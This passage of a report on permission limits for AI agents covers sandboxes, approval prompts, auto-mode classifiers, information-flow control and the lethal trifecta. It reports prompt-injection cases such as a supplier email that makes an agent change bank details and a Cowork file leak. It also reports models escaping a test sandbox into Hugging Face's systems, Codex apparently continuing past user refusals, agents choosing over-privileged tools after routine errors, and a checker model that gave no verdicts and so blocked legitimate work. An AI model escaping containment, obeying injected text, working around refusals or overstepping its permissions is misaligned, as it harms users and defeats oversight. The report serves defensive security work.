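Permissions can also be right for each agent but wrong for the team as a whole. Alhindi checked the invoice-paying team against Meta's Rule of Two, which warns against letting one agent combine reading untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to make changes or send information out. Every agent passed. Alhindi then used the list of capabilities to trace where text could travel, and found that a supplier's email could reach four agents that also received private data and could act.

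In 40 test runs with one malicious email, the attacker's note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and in seven runs that agent changed the supplier's account details at the bank. The attacker received no money, because the team had approved the invoices with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracts a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total. In 40 further runs, the note reached no agent. This kind of check requires a team whose structure is fixed in advance, so it doesn't suit agents that create other agents as they work.

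### Two readings of the July 2026 incident

All these results assume that the enforcing software works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Some commentators regard this as an ordinary isolation failure. Klonick (2026), a law professor, quotes the security specialist Dan Guido in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". She adds that OpenAI's account of models too capable to hold also serves as advertising for them. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) argues on engineering grounds that OpenAI hadn't designed the environment to hold hostile code,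 and that nearly everything that looked like an ability of the models also depended on weaknesses around them. Browser developers, by contrast, assume that someone will eventually break their sandbox, and they put further barriers and monitoring behind it.

Events in the weeks before the breach support this reading. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that it hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

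The other reading is that containment weakens as models become more capable. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" and concludes that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls when other safeguards are missing. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models found weaknesses that the tests had missed. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* took the incident as a sign of how hard powerful AI systems can be to contain. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

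The two readings are compatible, because a flaw in a sandbox's design does no harm until something inside finds it, and a model that finds more flaws will cause more breaches. But we can't tell from this incident how much greater ability contributed, because the environment was weak and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, which may have made them more inclined to look for a way out. A better test would be to put successive models in the same well-built environment and count the escapes.

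If the second reading is right, it matters most for the code that enforces a limit. A more able model is more likely to find a flaw in a filter, but its ability doesn't help it against a component that has no flaws. That favours components that are small or have survived years of attack. In Anthropic's products, the virtual-machine software and the standard sandboxing tools held up, but the company's own network filter failed. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and computer-checked proofs show that a program running on it can change only what its capabilities allow. The proofs cover specific configurations and assume that the hardware works correctly. They do not cover Alhindi's prototype, which is a debug build on an emulated processor.

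## When limits are too tight

When a limit blocks an operation that a legitimate task needs, the task fails or the agent waits for somebody to let it continue. People who get tired of being asked may loosen the limit themselves, so a tight limit can end up protecting less than a moderate one.

### Tasks that fail

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured how much legitimate work limits prevent by running six coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with individual security settings switched on and off. All six ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. Each task had a legitimate goal, and the researchers planted attacks in files and services the agent would come across. Scripts then checked which parts of the user's job were done and which of the attacker's aims were achieved. The percentages below are shares of those checks, not of whole tasks.

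| Setting | Legitimate checks passed, off → on | Attack checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Only listed commands allowed | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Listed dangerous commands blocked | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |

Cutting off the network stopped nearly every attack, but the agents passed 162 fewer legitimate checks, 161 of which needed a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install software packages from an online registry, and the installation also triggered a hidden upload of data to the attacker. Both the installation and the upload needed the network, so cutting it off prevented Claude Code from doing either.

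The command lists did much less harm to legitimate work. Blocking dangerous commands even improved the legitimate results, because one of the attacks had been spoiling the agents' reports. But with a list of allowed commands, half of the attack checks still passed. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a planted program from running directly, and the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list.

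These losses depend heavily on the tasks. Zhu and colleagues used two tasks for each of the four settings, and both network tasks needed the network. An agent that only tidies code in a local folder would lose nothing if its network access were blocked. The table therefore shows how much damage a limit does when it blocks something the task needs, but gives little indication of how often that happens in ordinary work.

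### A temporary container and a user's own files

Anthropic's products involve the same trade-off. Its chat app, claude.ai, runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. An attacker who took control of that code could reach very little of value to the user. The code can't do much for the user either, because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. For example, it could test a fix for the failing build on a copy of the project, but it couldn't change the project on the user's computer.

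Claude Code runs on that computer and can use its files, command line and network. Anthropic considers this access necessary for a coding agent to be of much use. With this access, a mistake can also destroy the user's work, so Claude Code needs the sandbox and the permission requests, which are mostly unnecessary in the container.

Cowork, with its virtual machine and shared folders, falls between the two. Anthropic found the limits in the first version too tight. The agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and the agent couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and left inside only the code that the agent runs. It also moved out the tool servers that users install locally, partly because some of them had to work with databases on the user's computer. For files, Anthropic made the limits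 finer instead of looser. A shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. With the last setting, an agent can edit a report but not delete it, although it could presumably still overwrite the text.

### Why isolation hides the agent from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It monitors running programs and alerts the security team when their behaviour looks like an attack. Cowork's agent runs in a virtual machine that keeps its own list of running programs, so the whole machine appears to the EDR as a single program. If the agent runs a command that copies every file in the shared folder, the EDR can't inspect that command.

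Logs retrieved afterwards are a poor substitute for live monitoring. Anthropic points out that when a malicious document leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. A monitor inside the virtual machine would capture the missing detail, but it would depend on a kernel that an attacker might take over. A company whose rules require live monitoring may therefore have to reject the better-isolated agent.

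### Requests that people stop reading

Many agents ask a person to approve a restricted operation instead of refusing it. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, rates human approval as the most secure option for sensitive operations, but warns that it is slow and prone to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

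Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of the launch. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't show that people were careless, because an agent that mostly asks for sensible things should mostly get approval. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because people can reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach.

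More direct evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. In each session, the text of one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains that drop, but not why testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk.

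Developers describe themselves as more attentive than that. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so reviewers may be more attentive to some operations than the overall approval rate suggests. These are self-reports, however, and the testers' results are a reason to discount them.

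Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the requests gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run.

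Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this by comparing a reviewer who answers five requests with one who answers hundreds. The testers' results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a selective policy refers 60% of dangerous operations to the user and allows the rest, and the user, who gets few requests, refuses 17% of the dangerous operations referred. The policy then stops about 10% of all dangerous operations. A stricter policy refers all of them, but among so many harmless requests that the user refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones, so it stops about half as many. An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects such attacks.

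### Asking less often

Anthropic's first response was the Claude Code sandbox. Inside it, the agent can edit the project and run commands without asking permission. It asks only when it tries to reach something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. That means people were interrupted less often, but the figure doesn't measure safety. Nobody seems to have tested whether people read the remaining 16% more carefully. Somebody also has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

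Anthropic's next response was auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, answers the approval requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing within the project need no check. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions.

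The roughly 83% figure comes from a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history.

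The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent that made 500 similar calls would be wrongly refused about twice. Usually the agent only has to retry, because it receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default.

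In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode's rate was higher than the 83% for the 52 real actions, probably because the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas the real actions were honest attempts to help that went too far. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical systems.

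Independent results are less favourable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checkers in three products on recorded actions. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and wrongly blocked 42% of authorised actions. The corresponding figures were 92% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 29% for Qwen Code. The test had only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and its cases must have been much harder to judge than the everyday calls on which Anthropic measured 0.4%. Still, it shows that the 83% is a poor guide to other kinds of action. Adding an explicit statement of what the user had authorised cut Claude Code's misses to 8% and its false blocks to 2%, and the other two checkers also improved.

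Replacing the checker with a stronger model didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to give a verdict in all 197 cases that reached Claude Code's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. In one set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The checker missed fewer harmful actions, but only because it blocked so many actions.

### Planning around the rules

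An agent can also avoid some refusals by planning with the rules in mind. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, using information-flow control. In this method, software marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, records who may read it, and restricts what the agent can do after reading it. Once the model has read a stranger's email, its whole conversation counts as untrusted, and any consequential action, such as a payment, needs a person's approval. The rules still allow the agent to send data without approval to people who already have the right to read that data.

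The study, which appeared in February 2026, measures how much an agent depends on a person. Let v be the number of calls in a task that break a rule and so need human intervention. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes. The task completion rate with at most k interventions is

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) / (all tasks).

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. TCR@∞ is the share it completes if a person will answer any number of its requests. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such rules, including work on systems that fix the plan in advance, compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones. Part of the loss those studies reported therefore came from working without a person, which the unprotected agents did not have to do.

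They compared four agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi also used. "Basic" requires approval before every consequential action. "Basic-IFC" requires it only when an action would break an information-flow rule. FIDES, an earlier system, also stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model reads a variable, its conversation becomes untrusted.

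The fourth agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES. The model receives the rules and the labels, along with instructions to justify opening a variable before it does so. It can then open the variable and accept the restrictions, or ask the user to endorse the contents as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, the user has to approve ten actions if the model opens the email, but only one request if the model asks for an endorsement. If the task is to summarise appointments, no consequential action follows, so the agent can open the text without asking the user.

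The results with GPT-5, averaged over repeated runs, were as follows.

| Agent | TCR@∞ | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

FIDES needed a person's help on about 22% of all tasks (78.9% minus 57.1%), and Prudentia on about 7%. Planning with the rules in mind cut the share of tasks that needed help by roughly two thirds and the number of interventions by more than 80%.

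The gain varied a lot between models. TCR@0 rose by nine percentage points with o3-mini and six with o4-mini, two smaller OpenAI reasoning models. With the older GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, TCR@0 fell from 50.3% to 42.5% and the HITL load rose from 7.8 to 23.8. The planning also made Prudentia about two to two and a half times as expensive per task as FIDES with GPT-4o, the only model with a cost estimate.

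No people took part in the study. Kolluri and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every request in a task that the agent completed. They also assumed that a person would stop any harmful action that came up for approval, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment usually failed to do. Prudentia relies on that assumption less often because it makes fewer approval requests. But some of its requests matter more, because a user who wrongly endorses a malicious email removes the check on every action that follows from it. The HITL load counts that endorsement as one intervention, the same as approving a single payment.

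### Whether over-restriction is only an inconvenience

A blocked operation does no damage of its own, and Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people quickly notice when a limit blocks something it should allow. One could conclude that, when in doubt, a limit should be too tight.

That is reasonable when the agent has another way to finish the task, as it usually does after a wrong refusal in auto mode. It is also reasonable when the people the limit interrupts can't loosen it. In Cowork's original design, for example, no process had the authority to let code run outside the virtual machine. A limit like that may block useful work, which can be serious if the task was an urgent repair, but the protection stays just as strong.

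Most users of Claude Code can loosen their own limits, and many do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a permission request. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These figures don't prove that permission requests caused users to loosen their limits, since some would have chosen broad access anyway. But Anthropic says that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards bypassing the checks, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that excessive, uninformative requests drive users to allow everything.

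Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. It expects supervising agents this way to become less effective as they write more complicated commands and people run several at once.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of removing approval altogether. With a model standing in for the human reviewer, the six agents passed 77.1% of the checks for legitimate work, and attacks passed 29.2% of the checks for attacks. When everything was approved automatically, these figures rose to 95.4% and 95.6%. The benefit varied widely by agent, with Qwen Code gaining 45 percentage points on legitimate work. Claude Code lost about one point and its attack figure rose from 43% to 100%, so removing approval in that setup greatly increased the risk with no gain in legitimate work.

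An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking and carried on working after the developer refused several of its requests. The developer couldn't tell whether Codex's new approach respected those refusals. Codex may have found a permitted approach, but refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole idea.

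The user of the GitHub assistant faces the same temptation, because the classic token already works. With a narrow token, the user may have to create it to fix the build and then widen it when a second repository turns out to be involved. Once the user goes back to the classic token, GitHub will accept the agent's requests without an error, so the user will get no reminder to remove the extra access.

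## When limits are too loose

A limit that is too loose produces no error message. The invoice-paying team on seL4 includes an agent that approves payments, and the kernel lets it call the bank's "approve" function. If someone sends a false invoice and the agent approves it, the kernel allows the call because the agent is rightly permitted to approve invoices. Alhindi points out that no capability check would detect the error, because a capability determines which functions an agent may call, not whether a particular call is correct.

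Alhindi limits the damage by splitting the bank into separate functions. Different agents handle approval and payment, so neither can move money alone. But if the approval agent accepts a false invoice, the payment agent has no obvious reason to refuse it. The bank also records which agent approved each payment, using an identity that the kernel supplies and no agent can fake. That record wouldn't expose the false invoice, because the right agent did approve it.

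Under-restriction means leaving harmful outcomes within an agent's reach. Those outcomes are the agent's exposure. Some of the exposure comes from permissions that the task doesn't need, such as the GitHub assistant's access to 49 other repositories while it summarises the issues in one. An engineer can remove those permissions without affecting the task. The approval agent's exposure is harder to reduce because the agent needs permission to approve invoices to do its job.

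### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a legitimate permission by using it on behalf of someone who doesn't hold it. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable form, could write debugging output to a file that the user named. It also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there.

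The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from both the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

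None of the obvious fixes would have worked. Banning output to other directories would have blocked useful work, and banning output to SYSX would have blocked users who had a right to write there. Protecting only the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use. That fixed the compiler, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

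Hardy's own solution was to use capabilities. The user gives the compiler a reference to an output file that the user is allowed to write to, and the compiler has its own reference to the statistics file. As in the `cat` example, the compiler no longer looks up files by name, and a user who has no reference to the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

An agent that obeys a stranger's bug report is also a confused deputy, since it uses the permission in the user's token to carry out the stranger's request. Capabilities help less here than in the compiler, where separate pieces of code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right reference. A model bases all its actions on one conversation that mixes the user's text with the stranger's, and it may use any reference it holds in response to either. Giving the model fewer references reduces what the stranger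 can gain, but doesn't ensure that it uses the rest only for the user's purposes.

### What an approved address allows

In the leak through Cowork's network filter, the agent also combined authority from two sources, using the user's permission to read the files and the attacker's key to upload them. The security company PromptArmor found the leak, and Willison (2026) summarised the attack in January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In Anthropic's words, "the sandbox worked perfectly", but it did not stop the upload.

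Anthropic's engineers concluded that each entry on the approved list is better understood as permission to use every function the agent can reach through that address. They had previously thought of the list as a set of destinations that were safe to contact. Cowork needs Anthropic's servers to run the model, but the same servers store files for anyone with a key. So whoever approves an address for one purpose has to find out what else it offers. A site that supplies software packages, for example, may also accept uploads.

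An approved server may contact other servers on an agent's behalf, so permission to contact one address can let the agent reach addresses that aren't on the list. Anthropic's repaired filter blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere in this way.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through a hijacked agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that the attacker controls, and can send information out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and sends email but has no private data has no secrets to leak. If an agent has private data and can send email but never reads an outsider's text, the attacker has no way to instruct it.

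The route for sending data out is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless", and they include loading an image or showing the user a link. An image's web address can contain stolen text, which the attacker's server receives when the agent's software requests the image. Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. The suppliers usually fixed the flaws by closing the outward route.

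A supplier can do this only in its own product. A user who connects one company's email tool to another's web browser may assemble the full trifecta even though both companies checked their own tools carefully. GitHub's server provides all three parts by itself. A stranger could use the coding assistant to get at private code through steps that the assistant's user might want individually. Parkinson and colleagues, who propose barring or pricing dangerous combinations, describe the trifecta as a property of the combination an agent holds, not of any single call. A monitor that judges each call separately will therefore miss it.

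Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule that Alhindi applied to the invoice team, limits an agent to two of these three properties within one session. Meta defines two of them more broadly than Willison does. It includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and deleting a file or making a payment as well as sending data out. The rule applies to a whole session because text that an agent has read stays in its conversation. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, Meta says that a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

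Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The designer can restrict it to mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. But a list of trusted senders would have let through the malicious email in Alhindi's experiment, which came from a supplier's usual address, as if the attacker had taken over the mailbox. A test environment is no use to someone who wants help with real mail. And a person may approve a draft without reading it, as Meta notes.

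The original diagram of the rule marked every pair of properties as safe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, a malicious bug report could contain instructions that lead an agent managing a public project to close all the other reports. Meta accepted the objection and changed the diagram. The company presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says that following it isn't enough to protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

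### Combination across several agents

A team can break the Rule of Two even if every agent in it complies, as Alhindi's invoice team did. Some of the routes between its agents were easy to overlook. The approval and payment agents received no messages from the agent that handled invoices, but all three used a ledger that recorded who did what for auditing. Malicious text in a supplier's email could pass into the invoice agent's notes in the ledger, and from there to the approval and payment agents.

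In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses gatekeeping and composition. Gatekeeping means that an agent may be unable to open a confidential file but able to approve another agent's access to it. Composition means that an agent's reach depends partly on what other agents can do and whether it can influence them.

Parisel's method is to map that influence. One agent can influence another if it writes something that the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages count in both directions, because the answer to a delegated task can carry an injection back to the agent that delegated it. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself, plus everything that any agent along a chain of influence may do. Parisel looks for three harmful patterns on this map:

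- An agent controls another agent's access to something and can also influence what that agent does.
- An agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it. In Parisel's example, one agent writes the evidence for a review, a second agent reads it and decides whether to release something, and the first agent then has access to the release.
- Agents linked by influence can together reach two areas that the organisation wants to keep apart, such as its financial controls and its production systems.

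A system meets the standard of least autonomy if it has none of these patterns, the organisation has explicitly authorised every link on the map, and no agent's effective autonomy spreads too widely.

Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many real problems it would find. The method is deliberately cautious and treats any possible influence as full control. Actual influence can be much weaker. In Alhindi's original team, the malicious note changed a supplier's account in seven of 40 runs.

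The map can also leave out dangerous links. It shows a link only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive resources. The organisation chooses the threshold. Parisel's example uses a threshold that detects links between Finance and Engineering, but it would show no links for a team whose permissions were all inside Finance. Alhindi's invoice team could easily be such a team, and Alhindi found the danger with a simpler check that has no threshold. An organisation could lower the threshold, but its staff would then have more links to review.

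### How loosely people set limits

The best evidence on how people set permissions comes from ordinary automation, not from AI agents. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test a program whenever someone changes it. They classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged because these scripts could write to the repository as well as read it.

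Few developers had chosen write access, which was GitHub's default at the time. A developer could narrow it by adding a `permissions` field to the workflow's file, but only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had the field. GitLab's equivalent service gave no write access to the code by default.

The 99.8% therefore measures how many workflows kept the default, which some of them needed. Koishybayev and colleagues drew their sample from repositories whose workflows changed the repository or used GitHub's programming interface, so the workflows often needed write access. But of the workflows that set the field, 62% were read-only, which suggests that many of the others could have worked with fewer permissions.

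Excess permissions do no harm while nobody uses them, and in ordinary systems most go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. An agent may use more of its permissions, because it chooses among all its tools each time it acts.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three standard tools and three with more privilege than the task needs, and any one of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A standard tool does this through the normal personnel process, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools skips them by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error,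 such as a lost connection. The agent's choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Newer models have replaced several of the 11, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

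Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one standard tool and in 35 more after trying two. No attacker was involved. After routine faults, the agent turned to a more powerful tool than it needed, which it could do only because somebody had granted it that tool.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models to test whether agents choose better when they have more information. They added a label to each tool's description that gave its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege score from 1 to 10. In the model that improved most, the labels halved the rate of over-privileged choices, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave the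 tool's response time had no such effect, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agents tried all three standard tools and then turned to a powerful one, although retrying any standard tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege helped further. In the best case, the labels and instruction together raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the rest, the agent used a powerful tool or didn't finish. Withholding the powerful tools would have prevented every over-privileged choice, but someone would have had to know in advance that the task didn't need them.

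### How far finer permissions help

In many of these cases, the permissions seem to have been too coarse. A permission to send money could specify the recipient and the largest amount, and an approved address could come with a list of permitted requests. LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, all commonly used to build agents, let developers choose which tools an agent has. But they don't check the values in each call against a policy before running it unless the developer adds that check.

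With LangChain's default settings, an unauthorised payout went through in a test. ScopeGate, an added check between the agent and its tools, blocked the same call. It confirms that the tool and the values in the call are authorised, caps the amount of money, guards against duplicate payments, and blocks anything that no rule allows. An adaptive attacker made 29 unauthorised attempts against it, and none succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, though ten are too few to show that it would rarely block real work.

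Checks like these would stop some of the attacks that got past seL4, such as using a function granted for paying a bill to pay the attacker. They work when the check can detect a difference between a harmful call and a legitimate one, and when the attacker can't alter the information the check relies on.

Suppose the invoice team's bank pays only accounts on its list of payees. An attacker who can alter the list can get around this limit. In the seven runs where the coordinating agent replaced a supplier's account details, the new account was on the list, so the next payment to that supplier would have satisfied the rule. An engineer could forbid the coordinator to change the list, but registering new suppliers is one of the jobs the user may give it.

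Other harmful calls are identical to legitimate ones. For example, an agent may ask to approve invoice 881, for £4,000, from a known supplier. The invoice may be genuine, or the supplier may never have delivered the goods. If the monitor has the same information in both cases, it has to make the same decision in both, so it will either approve the false invoice or block the genuine one. A more detailed rule about the call wouldn't help the monitor tell them apart.

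More information can help the monitor catch bad approvals. If it also checks the warehouse's delivery records, it can reject an invoice for goods that never arrived, and an attacker then has to falsify the delivery record too. This is worth doing, but it takes more than narrowing the permission. Somebody has to work out which facts separate a good approval from a bad one, and find a source for them that the attacker doesn't control.

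Letting an agent write free text leaves a similar gap. A policy can restrict an agent to one comment on issue 745, but the agent can still paste private code into that comment. A filter that searches for exact copies of the code would miss it if the agent paraphrased or encoded it. Finer permissions don't remove the trifecta either if the task is to read strangers' messages, look up private information and reply.

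Detailed rules are also hard to maintain. At Tymshare, Hardy found that each new clause allowing programs to open more files created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had legitimate reasons to open the files. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Those rules covered only one operation, and the programs that used it, such as the compiler, had fixed jobs that their programmers knew in advance.

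## Why one fixed limit does not suit every task, and how limits are set per task

The GitHub assistant's job changes with every request, unlike that of Tymshare's compiler, so permissions that fit one task will often be too tight or too loose for the next.

### Coverage and exposure

Coverage is the share of an agent's tasks that it can complete within a given grant. Suppose that each task t needs a set of permissions N(t), and that G is the grant. G covers the task if it contains all of N(t), so

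coverage(G) = (tasks with N(t) ⊆ G) / (all tasks).

Whoever sets the grant has to weigh coverage against exposure, the harm still within the agent's reach.

Enlarging a grant never reduces an agent's ability to complete its task or to do harm. If a grant contains everything a task needs, so does any larger grant. Any harmful series of calls possible under the smaller grant also remains possible, because the agent still has every permission those calls use. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses the second point in its defence, assuming that risk never falls as the set of available tools grows.

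These statements are about what an agent can do, which may differ from what it does. An agent with fewer tools may make fewer mistakes and finish more tasks, as the restricted agent did in Betser and colleagues' tests, but it could in principle have finished the same tasks with the larger set.

A fixed grant with full coverage must therefore contain N(t) for every task t. The agent then holds all of those permissions during each task, even one that needs only two of them.

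### Three fixed grants for the GitHub assistant

Suppose the user gives the assistant 100 tasks. (The numbers are invented.) Seventy require only reading one repository, 25 also require changing it, and five require changing a second repository as well. The second repository is different each time, and the user can't tell in advance which of the other 49 it will be.

The table shows how many repositories the agent could change, which is a rough measure of exposure. The last column gives the total over all 100 tasks.

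| Grant | Tasks covered | Repositories the agent could change during a task | Total over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: read one repository | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle: read and write one repository | 95 | 1 | 100 |
| Broad: read and write all 50 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| A separate grant for each task | 100 | 0, 1 or 2 | 35 |

Moving from the middle grant to the broad one lets the agent complete five more tasks but multiplies the exposure by 50. A fixed grant for six repositories would have been enough, but the user would have had to know in advance which six.

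Separate grants for each task allow the agent to complete every task with a total of 35, from 25 tasks with one writable repository and five with two. This is lower than the middle grant's total because the agent has no write access during the 70 reading tasks. Only the narrow grant has a lower total, but it leaves 30 tasks undone.

The count is crude because it gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a company's main product. It also leaves out errors in the separate grants and the effort of setting them. A user who had to create 100 tokens by hand would soon go back to the broad token, so per-task grants are practical only if software proposes them.

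### Harm that needs no extra permission

Even if an agent gets exactly the permissions each task needs, some harm remains possible. When a harmful outcome requires only permissions that the task also needs, any grant that covers the task also allows that outcome.

Fixing the build is such a task. The agent must write to the repository, and the same permission lets it hide a back door in the fix or delete the failing test so the build appears to work. The false invoice that the approval agent accepted was another case.

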